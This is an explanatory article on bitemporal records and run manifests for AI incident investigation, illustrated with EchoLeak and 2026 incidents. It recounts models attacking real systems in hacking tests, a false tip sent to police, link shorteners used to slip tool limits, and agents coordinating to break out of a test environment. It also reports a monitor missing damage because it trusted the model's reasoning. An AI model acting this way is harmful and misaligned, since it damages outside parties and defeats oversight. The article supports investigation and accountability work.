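# Bitemporal Provenance Records for Investigating AI Incidents

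## What an investigator has to reconstruct, and how records with two dates work

When an AI system causes harm, investigators have to establish what the system had been shown, which model and instructions were running, and which rules applied to the case when it acted. All of this may have changed before they begin. Developers replace models, companies rewrite policies, and ordinary software discards the old version of a fact when someone saves a new one. A bitemporal record prevents this loss. It stores each fact with the period during which the fact was true in the world and the period during which the record system held that version of it. A correction is added as a new row, and the old row stays. Database researchers developed the idea with fields such as finance, medicine and law in mind, where someone may have to account for a decision long after making it.

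### What an investigation needs

The system that acts in an AI incident consists of a model and the text and code around it. The weights are the learned numbers that make up the model, and a checkpoint is a copy of them saved at one moment. The system prompt is a set of instructions that the operator, usually the company offering the product, places before the user's text. A specification is a published or internal document in which a developer describes how its model should behave. The transcript is the stored sequence of a model's inputs, written reasoning, tool calls and outputs in one run. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) also includes tool replies and metadata, such as timestamps and error codes, in the contents of such logs. These parts change on different schedules. For instance, a checkpoint trained under one version of a specification may still serve users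 after the developer has published the next version.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes two incidents caused by changes that users never saw. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o excessively flattering. The company later wrote that several changes that had each looked beneficial may have caused the problem in combination. In May 2025, a change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. An investigator would need that week's version of GPT-4o and its training history, but for Grok might need only a few lines of prompt text and the hours they were in use.

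Ezell and colleagues focus on agents, AI systems that use tools such as a browser or an email account to carry out tasks. They start from the possible causes of an incident and ask what evidence would reveal each one. Some causes lie in the system: its training data, the learning method, the system prompt, or the scaffolding, which is the code that assembles the model's prompts and passes its requests to tools. Others lie in the context, such as a vague task or a web page containing malicious text. The rest are what they call cognitive errors, visible failures to notice, understand, decide or act properly. They note that the term does not imply a human-like mind. To test for these causes, an investigator needs three kinds of information.

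| Kind of information | What it covers | What belongs in an incident report | What the developer should keep for investigators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | All inputs and outputs of the model and of the code around it, including outside content and written reasoning | Redacted logs, or the parts that are not sensitive | Complete logs with timestamps and identifiers for user, session and model |
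| System documentation and access | Design and training documents, change logs, settings, access to the model | Exact model and system version, links to public documents, settings such as the random seed | Full documentation, a change log for each model version, secure access to the same version |
| Tool information | What each tool is, what it lets the agent do, what state it was in | Name, version, permitted actions, instructions for use | The agent's calls, the tool's replies and errors, and its state before, during and after |

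Reporting and keeping are split because the person who notices an incident is often a user or an outside researcher without access to the logs, while the developer who has them cannot publish other people's prompts. So the developer keeps the sensitive part and hands it over on request. The retention period, meaning how long an organisation keeps a record before deleting it, therefore sets a deadline for any inquiry. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it had detected a breach of its usage policies.

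An investigator can learn what the system had been shown from activity logs and tool information, and what was running from documentation, version numbers and logged system prompts. But the eighteen items on Ezell and colleagues' list don't include the rules in force. The change logs they ask for cover training data, feedback, learning methods and scaffolding. A shop's refund policy, or the version of a specification that a developer had adopted that week, would be recorded only if its text happened to be in the prompt. Rules are also what people most readily change retroactively, which is the situation that records with two periods handle best.

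### EchoLeak, and what public reports leave out

Ezell and colleagues try out their framework on EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software. An attacker sends the victim an email containing hidden instructions, which the victim never has to click on. Later the victim asks Copilot a question, and Copilot retrieves the email along with other material. The underlying language model then follows the hidden instructions and leaks private data. Security researchers call this an indirect prompt injection because the attacker's instructions reach the model through retrieved content rather than the user's input.

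The public record of this flaw has little detail. According to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Microsoft's advisory called the problem "AI command injection in M365 Copilot" and classified it as critical. The entry in GCVE, a public database of software vulnerabilities, has a code for the general category (injection), a link to Microsoft's advisory, and the date Microsoft last updated the data, 20 February 2026, about eight months after the disclosure. The date shows that someone edited the entry, but not what it contained before.

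With only this information, Ezell and colleagues could only sketch the causes. Copilot's scaffolding caught neither the malicious input nor the harmful output, but its design is not public. An attacker had placed a request in an inbox that Copilot could read, but outsiders don't know well which wordings set off the failure. The model may have failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's own request, or it may have distinguished them and complied anyway. These explanations presumably call for different fixes, and no public document shows which is right. An investigator would need the email as Copilot received it, the intermediate prompts, the outputs, the written reasoning, and the change logs for Copilot's defences and for the patch. Even the reasoning would be imperfect evidence, since what a model writes down does not always match the process that produced its answer.

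EchoLeak is fairly typical. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) compiles 487 records of publicly disclosed events involving AI agents, each with a supporting quotation. For 390 of them, the sources give no information on whether safeguards worked, and the agent's access to tools is unknown for all 487. The registry classes EchoLeak as a demonstrated capability rather than realised harm, because no source documents a customer who was harmed by it. The records are a sample of what people chose to disclose, so the figures measure only what was published, and companies may well hold better logs.

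The list of what to keep has grown since 2025. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) draws on input from 23 experts on incidents in which someone attacks an agent. It proposes adding the agent's reads from and writes to its memory, the chain of delegation back to the person or agent that started the task, and the messages agents send one another. It also recommends that developers store the full context, everything the model had available to process, in tamper-proof form, because text an attacker has manipulated may exist only while the run lasts.

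### Valid time and recorded time

Valid time is the period during which a fact held in the world, such as the days on which a rule was in force. Recorded time is the period during which a record system held a given version of the fact. The two differ whenever someone records a fact late, early or incorrectly. Valid time can lie in the future, since staff may enter a rule today that begins next month. Recorded time cannot extend past the present, and the database sets it automatically, so ordinary users cannot backdate an entry.

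Neither name is universal. *Temporal Databases* (2019), a slide deck from the PostgreSQL conference PGCon, lists five pairs of terms from different authors, including "actual time" and "record time". It describes valid time as the history of the thing and transaction time, the usual research term for recorded time, as the history of the database. Developers of AI memory systems have added other names. *post-graph-rag* (2026), which describes a store of facts for language models to draw on, uses "belief time" and explains that this axis is for reconstructing a past answer, not the past state of the world.

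The first phase of research on the several kinds of time that data can have ran from 1956 to 1985, according to *Temporal Data Management* (Böhlen, Dignös and colleagues, 2018). In the 1990s, researchers produced a consensus glossary and tried to add support for time to SQL, the standard language for querying databases. The SQL effort failed, largely because they could not win over the major vendors. The same paper describes transaction time as the basis for accountability and traceability. Of the two dates, it is the one that ordinary business databases most often lack.

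The SQL:2011 standard, adopted in December 2011, added support for two kinds of table. In an application-time period table, each row has a start and an end for valid time, which users fill in and may change. In a system-versioned table, the database records the period during which each row was current and keeps the old row when someone updates or deletes it. A table can combine both, which makes its rows bitemporal.

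An as-of query is a question put to the records as they stood at a chosen past moment. Its full form needs two dates, the day the question is about and the day whose state of the records is to supply the answer. Write a row's valid time as [v₁, v₂) and its recorded time as [r₁, r₂). The query for valid date v and recorded date r returns the rows for which

v₁ ≤ v < v₂ and r₁ ≤ r < r₂.

*TGMS* (2026), which describes a database built for AI agents, defines a snapshot of the database's contents this way. Investigators often ask such questions in plain words. *NovaFabric* (2026), a paper on a recorder for agent runs, gives the example of an auditor who wants to know which model processed a person's data on 15 March.

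The round bracket on the right means that a period includes its start but not its end. According to the PostgreSQL wiki, this usual convention lets neighbouring records for the same thing fit together without special handling. If one rule ends on 1 March and the next begins on 1 March, only the later rule applies that day. If both ends were inclusive, both rules would apply on 1 March unless someone remembered to end the earlier one on 28 February. In a database that counts in seconds or fractions of seconds, an inclusive end would have to be the last moment before midnight, which depends on how finely the clock divides time.

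### A refund refused on 10 March

Suppose that a customer bought a kettle on 24 January and asked for a refund on 10 March, 45 days later. The shop's support agent, an AI system, looked up the refund window, found 30 days, and refused. On 12 March staff recorded that a 60-day window had applied since 1 March. Management had approved it in February and nobody had entered it. The bitemporal table now looks like this:

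| Row | Refund window | Valid from | Valid to | Recorded from | Recorded to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 days | 1 January | open | 1 January | 12 March |
| B | 30 days | 1 January | 1 March | 12 March | open |
| C | 60 days | 1 March | open | 12 March | open |

Until 12 March, row A was the only row, and neither of its periods had an end. The correction gave A's recorded time an end and left the rest of the row unchanged. It then added row B, which records the 30-day window for the weeks when it actually applied, and row C, which records the new window.

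An investigator who asks about 10 March as recorded on 10 March gets row A, the only row whose recorded time contains that date, and the answer is 30 days. Asking about 10 March as recorded on 20 March returns row C, and the answer is 60 days. Both answers are correct. The agent applied the rule the shop had on file, but the customer was entitled to the money. The shop should pay the refund and look at how its staff enter policy changes. Retraining the agent would not fix the problem.

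If the first of these queries returned all of row A as stored today, the reconstruction would include later knowledge, because the last column has a closing date of 12 March, which no one could have known on 10 March. *TGMS* therefore requires that an answer hide any closing date later than the recorded date in the query. It also requires that, at every recorded date, the valid periods for one fact never overlap, so the shop's table can never give two refund windows for the same day.

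If the shop kept only the latest rule, its table would show a single limit of 60 days, and an investigator who found that the agent had refused a 45-day-old purchase would wrongly conclude that it had made a mistake. This error is plausible, since in a test of *Quipu* (2026), a database that keeps the history of its rules, 50 decisions that were correct under the rule then in force all failed under the amended one. Adding valid time alone would not prevent the error, because the shop would then have rows B and C, which still give 60 days for 10 March.

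A table with recorded time alone would clear the agent, but it would not show the customer's entitlement. It would show 30 days up to 12 March and 60 days afterwards, just as it would if the shop had lengthened the window on 12 March without backdating the change. Banu (2026) makes the general point that one date cannot distinguish a change in the world after a decision from a later correction to the record. The point appears in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, a paper mostly about parallels between gene regulation and agent software. This difference matters a lot in an audit, and in the refund case it decides whether the customer gets the money.

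A plain change log, the kind most software keeps, does somewhat better. An entry for 12 March might read "refund window changed from 30 to 60", and an investigator can work backwards from it to the value on file on 10 March. The log includes the effective date of 1 March only if someone typed it into a comment. Suppose the agent also refused another customer on 3 March, and staff discover on 25 March that the new window had actually begun on 5 March. The correct window for 3 March is then 30 days as recorded on 10 March, 60 days as recorded on 20 March, and 30 days again as recorded on 30 March. A bitemporal table returns each of these from the same query with a different date. With the change log, the investigator must collect the entries, discard those later than the chosen date, and work out which days each remaining entry affected. Even if the log contains all the information, someone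 has to do this by hand for every rule the agent consulted, and two people may reconstruct the history differently.

The example uses whole days, which are too coarse for real systems. If the agent had refused a third customer at 9 a.m. on 12 March and staff had saved their correction at 2 p.m., a table with daily dates would put the refusal after the correction. Finer timestamps fix this on one machine, but the clocks on different machines may disagree, which Pustozerova and colleagues mention among the technical obstacles to reporting agent incidents.

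Some systems described as having two times implement only part of the scheme. *LEDGER* (2026), on auditable memory for agents, defines valid time and recording time separately, then adopts a restricted setting in which they coincide. That is reasonable for many conversations, where people mention a change as it happens, but a memory built that way cannot record both dates for a rule announced on 12 March with effect from 1 March. In *post-graph-rag*, facts stored before the recording-date field existed lack that date, and the system treats them as always known. An investigator relying on that default could conclude that a system had information earlier than it did.

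Recorded time gives the date of an entry, which can differ from the date when people learned the fact, and no design removes this limit. The shop's managers, for example, knew about the 60-day window in February. Some databases also store decision time, which is when somebody settled the matter. An investigator assigning responsibility among the shop's staff would look at that date.

### The run manifest

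An as-of query shows which rule the shop's records held when the agent refused the refund, but not whether the agent used that rule. The agent might have used a copy of the policy saved in February, or an older figure that somebody had typed into its system prompt. To find out, an investigator needs a run manifest, which lists the exact weights, system prompt, tools, retrieved data and rules used for a given action.

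How the manifest refers to these things matters a great deal, because the owner of a label such as "latest" can later attach it to something else. According to *NovaFabric*, agents routinely call models whose weights and routing change without notice, so by the time of the inquiry, "latest" may point to a model that did not exist on the day of the incident. Numbered labels are better. The sample record in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) lists the agent's version, the model and the prompt version ("rca-prompt-v7.2"). Even so, an investigator has to trust that nobody edited version 7.2 and saved it under the same name.

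A hash removes the need for that trust. It is a short fingerprint computed from data, and it changes if even one character of the data changes. If the manifest holds the hash of the system prompt, and the shop later presents a text as the prompt from 10 March, the investigator can hash that text and compare the two hashes. For the refund, the two kinds of reference might look like this:

| Part of the run | A reference that can drift | A reference to fixed content |
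|---|---|---|
| Weights | "support-model-latest" | Hash of the checkpoint |
| System prompt | "current refund prompt" | Hash of the full text, with the text in storage |
| Tools | "orders lookup" | Version number, and hash of the description given to the model |
| Retrieved data | "the customer's order" | Copy of the order as the tool returned it |
| Rule | "refund policy" | Row A, with the valid date and recorded date of the lookup |

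Pustozerova and colleagues propose a workable rule for external data. The developer can record just a version number if the source keeps its versions, but should store the full content if it doesn't or if the agent can write to the source. An agent's own memory is the clearest case for a full copy, since the agent may overwrite information soon after relying on it.

The weights are harder, because most companies that deploy agents rent the model from a provider and never receive a file they could hash. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) describes a partial remedy in TRACE, a research framework for auditing agents. Because a model's name may not always lead to the same model, TRACE logs both the name the researcher requested and the identifier the provider reported back. A mismatch is useful evidence, but a match shows only that the provider reported the requested name. TRACE also saves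 the complete context before each call to the model.

Nobody can turn a hash back into the text it came from. If the shop deletes its old prompts after 30 days and keeps its manifests for five years, an investigator in the fourth year can detect a false copy of a prompt but cannot recover the true one. The manifests also need protection, since anyone able to rewrite them could insert new hashes to match new content. A tamper-evident log protects them by letting anyone who checks it detect a later alteration or deletion. Certificate Transparency uses such logs for the certificates that identify websites. Where many runs feed into one another, investigators can join their manifests into a provenance graph, which links each output or action to the inputs, model, tools and people that produced it.

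With both the content and the manifest, an investigator can attempt a replay, which means re-running a past decision from stored inputs, either unchanged or with one part swapped. For the refund, they would restore the checkpoint, the prompt and the customer's order, then run the case with row C in place of row A. If the agent now grants the refund, the outdated rule explains the refusal. If it still refuses a 45-day-old purchase under a 60-day window, there was also a second fault, which the staff's late entry had hidden. A model can give different answers to the same input, so a careful investigator would repeat the replay many times under each rule. For the same reason, Ezell and colleagues want the incident report to include the random seed and the temperature, the setting that controls how much the output varies.

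## Anthropic's 2026 search for break-ins by its own models

In July 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, began searching its stored transcripts for test runs in which a model had broken into a real computer system. It published its findings within a week and revised them several times over the next two months. Because Anthropic had kept the transcripts and the models that produced them, it could re-run parts of the incidents. But it had no correct record of how the test machines were connected, and its first report treated what the models had written about their situation as proof of what they believed.

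### The July scan and what it missed

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model receives a fictional scenario and has to break into a machine to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic uses them to measure hacking ability, so it ran them without the safeguards that block such activity in its products. It started the review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs. It halted all cyber evaluations on the first day and had identified three incidents by the next. When it made the incidents public on 30 July, it had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed an intrusion.

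In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for a fictional target with nearly the same name and took data from the company in four separate runs. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package on a public registry. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details that leaked from one of them. An internal research model lost contact with its assigned target and broke into an unrelated company's system while looking for it. Irregular, an outside firm, had built all the test environments.

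In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found a set of runs with internet access that its July scan had missed. One of them contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, attributes the miss to the use of an agentic search, in which AI agents look for relevant material. Anthropic had chosen this method because there were a great many transcripts and it wanted to disclose quickly. The company also changed its description of the 141,000 runs, from those in which Claude could have obtained internet access to those in which Anthropic had *believed* that it could. A search limited to those runs would inevitably miss any in which Claude had access without the company realising it.

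Anthropic then searched far more widely and in a different way.

| | July scan | Scan reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | 141,006 | About 481 million |
| Where they came from | Cyber evaluations that Anthropic thought could have reached the internet | All transcripts of its Frontier Red Team, many other evaluations, training environments, logs of subagents and more |
| Method | Agentic search | A pass for signs of internet access, then a review by Claude of the 9.2 million transcripts flagged |
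| Result | Three incidents | The same three and the January one, with no others of similar or worse severity |

The first stage searched the transcripts for public network addresses and web addresses, and flagged about 2 per cent of the transcripts. It therefore did not depend on anyone's record of which machines were online. The scan also found all four known incidents again. This is a useful check but a limited one, because Anthropic already knew what those incidents looked like.

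Few people or programs had looked at these records before July. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, posted on 31 August 2026, Anthropic explained that it had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the fact. About seven months passed before anyone looked at the January transcript, so a six-month retention period would have destroyed it first.

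### The prompt and the network

In all four incidents, Anthropic's prompt told the model that it had no internet access, but the test machines were online. Anthropic attributed this to a misunderstanding with Irregular, and neither firm knew of it until the July review.

A run manifest that covered only the prompt would not have exposed the error. An investigator could have used a hash to confirm that nobody had altered the stored prompt, but not that the prompt described the machine correctly. To cover the network, a manifest needs a measurement, such as the result of trying to reach an outside address just before the run. Anthropic now asks firms that test its pre-release models with reduced safeguards to verify the configuration before every evaluation begins.

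It also asks them to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access"). If the network is misconfigured, the claim becomes false, but the instruction still applies, so the model can follow it and an investigator can check the transcript against it. The prompts in the four incidents did not specify which systems were in scope, so investigators had no such rule to check against.

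In a bitemporal record, the correction to the configuration would have a recorded time starting on 23 July 2026 and a valid time reaching back to the earliest affected run. That earliest date changed. On 30 July, Anthropic would have said the first known incident took place in April, but on 9 September the answer was January. Both answers were honest, and someone checking whether the company had disclosed everything it knew in July would need the July answer.

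### What the models believed, in July and in September

On 30 July Anthropic wrote that the models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of the simulation. It judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of alignment, meaning a fault in the test set-up more than in the models' dispositions. The evidence was the models' written reasoning, in which Mythos 5 in particular repeatedly called the internet simulated.

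By 31 August the company had added two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and recklessness, and wrote that the models *may* have interpreted the evidence so as to keep their belief. On 9 September it went further. It now thought that the reasoning had been biased towards concluding that the internet was simulated, despite considerable evidence to the contrary. Anthropic also conceded that the model's own statements had been too thin a basis for its strong claim about what the model believed. The three accounts of the Mythos 5 run fit into a bitemporal table like this:

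| Anthropic's account of the Mythos 5 run | Valid time | Recorded from | Recorded to |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model believed the software registry was part of the simulation | The hours of the run, between April and July 2026 | 30 July | 31 August |
| The model may have interpreted the evidence so as to keep that belief | The same hours | 31 August | 9 September |
| The model's reasoning was biased towards "simulated", and its written statements do not settle what it believed | The same hours | 9 September | open |

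The recorded dates here are publication dates, and Anthropic's researchers presumably changed their minds somewhat earlier. Valid time is the same in every row because only the account of the run changed. In the refund window case, the rule itself changed on 1 March and the shop recorded the change late. A table with only valid time would hold three conflicting descriptions of the same hours and no way to order them.

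The July statement has to stay in the record because Anthropic acted on it. It first paused evaluations, hardened the test environments and added monitoring, as one would expect from a company that thought its problem was operational. A reviewer who had only the September account might conclude that Anthropic had known about the biased reasoning all along and chosen to fix something else, while one who had only the July account would be wrong about the cause. The old explanation also persists in other people's writing. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, a news story about the September report, still explains the incidents by saying that the environment misled the model and "the model believed it".

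Anthropic in effect kept both statements by leaving the July page up and publishing a new one. When the September report came out, the July page had one correction note, dated 3 August, about the name of an OpenAI evaluation. Its sentences about belief were unchanged and had no note that the company had changed its view.

In July Anthropic wrote that the harmful package had been available for roughly an hour. The September report gave about 90 minutes, and a note added the next day corrected this to less than an hour. The same note withdrew a statement that the research model had got into several neighbouring systems, since it had got into only one. Because the note gives the old and the new wording, a reader can work out what the page contained on 9 September. But the correction did not reach every place where the fact appeared, whereas a database would have had only one row to supersede.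 In the corrected report, the description of one chart still describes the model breaking into "neighboring hosts and their cloud accounts".

### Re-running the stored transcripts

The September account relies mostly on experiments that need a complete transcript and the original weights. The main one is resampling, a form of replay. Researchers cut the transcript at a chosen action, optionally edit the text before the cut, and have the same model continue from there many times. Another model then grades each continuation. In experiments longer than one step, a Claude model simulates the tools' responses, because repeating the attack on the real systems would be irresponsible.

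| Point in the run | What the researchers changed | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, about to commit to publishing the package | Added signs that the system was real, such as certificate details | Wrote that the target might be real in 88% of samples, up from about 11%, but went ahead about as often (roughly 45%) |
| Mythos 5 | Added one line identifying the host as live on the public internet | Never used the original route, though in 22% of samples it looked for a simulated way to upload |
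| Research model, where it had recognised a real company and stopped | Nothing | Stopped within ten actions in 5.5% of samples |
| Research model, same point | Made the company look fictional | Never stopped |
| Opus 4.7, on finding the real company | Added a registration record showing a business several years old | Engaged the site in about 67% of samples, against 69% without the change |
| Opus 4.7, same point | Added a banner stating that access was not permitted | Engaged the site in about 23% of samples, almost always only to read |

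These results separate causes that look alike in the transcripts. Opus 4.7 had already identified its target as real, so more evidence of that made little difference. Evidence that nobody had authorised the attack did make a difference. Signs that the target was real changed what Mythos 5 wrote much more than what it did.

The research model's result also undermined an inference from July. Anthropic had noted that its most recent model stopped when it realised the target was real. It warned against drawing conclusions from three cases, but gave this as one reason for cautious optimism. Resampling showed that the stop was probably luck. A transcript records only one of the many paths a model could have taken, and a developer can estimate how often each path would occur only if it still has the checkpoint.

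Anthropic acknowledges that edited text and invented tool replies cannot fully reproduce the original environment. Most of the earlier transcript stays in place, so a model may misbehave partly because it is continuing the misbehaviour already there. The graders were also language models, and staff could not check all of their output by hand. The company therefore trusts comparisons between conditions more than any single rate, which seems the right way to read the table above.

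Anthropic also used the transcripts to interrupt the run with a question, as if a person had stepped in. At many points in the Mythos 5 transcript, it asked whether the model's actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to publishing the package, about 88 per cent of its answers acknowledged a possible real-world effect. This share fell to about 15 per cent by action 250 of roughly 1,880 and later to nearly zero, then jumped to around 40 per cent after action 1,690.

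That jump coincided with a compaction. When a run outgrows the amount of text a model can take in at once, the software replaces the earlier part with a shorter version. The Mythos 5 run had two compactions, so in its later stages the model was working from less text than an investigator sees in the full transcript. To establish what the model had been shown when it took a given action, the investigator also needs the compacted text. This supports the expert recommendation to store the full context.

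Anthropic also used a stored checkpoint to examine one of its decisions. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5. One included some early training tasks meant to teach the model appropriate boundaries, for example by rewarding it for accepting that a task was impossible. The other left them out and changed how training treated unnecessary clarifying questions. Anthropic chose the second version because staff found it much more usable, and its slightly worse results on alignment tests were within the usual variation between runs. After the incidents, researchers resumed training from a midway checkpoint with more of the boundary tasks. The resulting model averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, against about 4.1 for Mythos 5. The company now calls leaving the tasks out a mistake "stemming from imperfect information". Outsiders can assess that explanation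 only if the test results from the time of the decision are kept alongside the new ones.

### Written reasoning as evidence of what a model knew

Anthropic had good reason to stop inferring the model's beliefs from its written reasoning. It showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool reply from the run, without the preceding context, and asked whether the reply came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged that 79 per cent of the replies pointed to a real system. In the run itself, the model had clearly labelled incoming evidence as real only three times, in about 1 per cent of its actions. So the model could recognise the evidence, but something in its accumulated context led it to write otherwise.

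The model's answers to questions were also unreliable as testimony. The share acknowledging possible harm rose from 13 to 27 per cent when researchers presented the question as a private note that operators would not read. When the model admitted some chance of harm and researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56 per cent of cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7 per cent. The answers are also new samples, so they show how the model responds when interrupted at that point, which is not quite the same as what was happening during the original run.

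The third method examines activations, the numbers that a model computes as it processes text. Anyone with the transcript and the weights can compute them again. Anthropic used one tool that turns activations into a written description and another that measures how closely they match the pattern that usually precedes a given word. Mythos 5 explicitly referred to a simulated environment in 234 of its actions, and for 44 of them the written descriptions indicated that the environment was real. This looks like unspoken doubt that the environment was simulated, but the description tool can make things up, and Anthropic calls the results inconclusive on their own.

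The September report does not establish that Mythos 5 knew it was attacking real systems. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading. Anthropic still trusts written reasoning and answers to questions more than its other methods, because researchers have the most experience in interpreting them. This is slightly at odds with the July error, which came from relying on written reasoning alone. The reasoning can reasonably be treated as a reliable record of what the model wrote, but it can support a claim about what the model believed only when other evidence, such as behaviour under changed conditions, agrees with it.

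Automated searches have the same weakness. Anthropic ran an offline monitor, which reviews transcripts after the fact, on the Mythos 5 run. The monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions, because the model's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. In the scan of 481 million transcripts, Claude reviewed the 9.2 million flagged by the first pass and picked out the Mythos 5 run. Still, the scan might have missed a run with equally persuasive reasoning and less conspicuous damage.

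### The January run

In the fourth incident, an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to end the task, but a fault in Anthropic's test software blocked the command. It tried to give up seven more times. Between these attempts, it found a way onto the internet, got into an outside party's machine and read one person's information.

Anthropic examined this run less thoroughly than the other three because, it said, it had found the run later and the checkpoint came from an older model trained on a significantly different mix of tasks. It read the model's reasoning and asked it follow-up questions, but left the run out of the resampling tests it used to compare its models. The model never described the environment as simulated in its reasoning. It treated the machines as part of the exercise in 87 per cent of its reasoning passages, and considered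 that they might belong to someone else in about 1 per cent. When asked whether it had authorisation, it always said yes. Anthropic found this incident less worrying than the others, mostly because the model repeatedly tried to stop, and left the fuller inquiry to METR.

The follow-up questions imply that Anthropic still had the January checkpoint, or something very close to it, in August or September. The released Opus 4.6 would have been a poor substitute because training had continued after the early checkpoint. An investigator could not tell from a log entry reading only "Opus 4.6" which of the two had acted.

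### Forms submitted to real websites

On 9 October, Anthropic reported more cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude models had run commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, bypassed restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool for fetching pages. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House, notified each agency, and considered the cases much less severe than those of July and September. The new cases are consistent with the September scan, which had ruled out only other incidents of similar or worse severity.

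The best-documented case is a false tip to the police. On 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5 was carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. It submitted a message claiming to have seen someone matching the description, although the page contained no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, giving out personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to submit forms in general. Because those rules survive, an investigator considering whether a false witness statement counts as destructive can at least consult the wording that applied at the time.

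Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), citing the Philadelphia station 6abc, reports that Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. The company told the police on 7 October. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that officers then found the message in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded. The police called the delay of more than two months in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

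Both sides therefore had the tip on file, correctly dated, for all that time, and nobody at either end knew about it. A bitemporal database would not have helped, because its recorded time would have been 18 July too. To assess a delay like this, an investigator also needs the date when a person or a monitor first noticed the entry. Anthropic has since cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. According to Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the disclosed behaviour had occurred in ordinary internal use as well as in evaluations.

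### What outside investigators have published

By the time the September report appeared, Anthropic had signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of the four incidents. METR may see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. The agreement runs for an initial eight weeks and can be extended. As of early December 2026, METR does not appear to have published any findings, so the account of the four incidents is still mainly Anthropic's own. Others can check Anthropic's reading of the Mythos 5 transcript, which the company has released, but they would need access to the model to repeat the resampling.

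METR has published reviews of a different document, Anthropic's August risk report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) used only the internal version of that report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but made no redactions. METR's November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on much more non-public data. Anthropic could again redact non-public information, but METR could disclose whether it had and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material. A similar clause would be valuable in the incident inquiry, since readers could then tell whether information was missing from the evidence itself or only from the published report.

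In August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported another incident, in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of its 43 test runs. The institute had deliberately switched on internet access, so in this case its record of the configuration matched the machines. It published an independent report on 23 October, the same day that Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

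## The outside investigation of the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had been testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks that each agent was meant to do alone. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another, and about 700 joined the attack. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents obtained credentials, limited internal data and private code from Hugging Face. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it with Hugging Face the next day.

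OpenAI let outside researchers investigate while its own inquiry was still running. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of the research organisation METR, working with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, published their findings on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's technical report. METR took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report beforehand, and checking its claims was not part of their brief.

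### What the investigators received

The three worked at OpenAI's premises for six days over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI set the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed anything, how they collaborated, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself contributed.

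| Material | What the investigators got | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | About 1,300, nearly all from 7 to 13 July, with the models' raw written reasoning and, OpenAI attested, no redactions | Approximate start and end times, but no times for single actions; small gaps in most |
| Messages between agents | About 1.2 million entries, which made up more than 70,000 messages and files | OpenAI copied them on 20 July, a week after the period ended |
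| Staff | Conversations with nine researchers | |
| OpenAI's internal systems | Datasets on request | No direct access |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model | Heavy use for analysis, without the filters that block hacking-related requests | The same model had taken part in the attack |
| The internal research model that drove the attack | Its transcripts | No way to query it |

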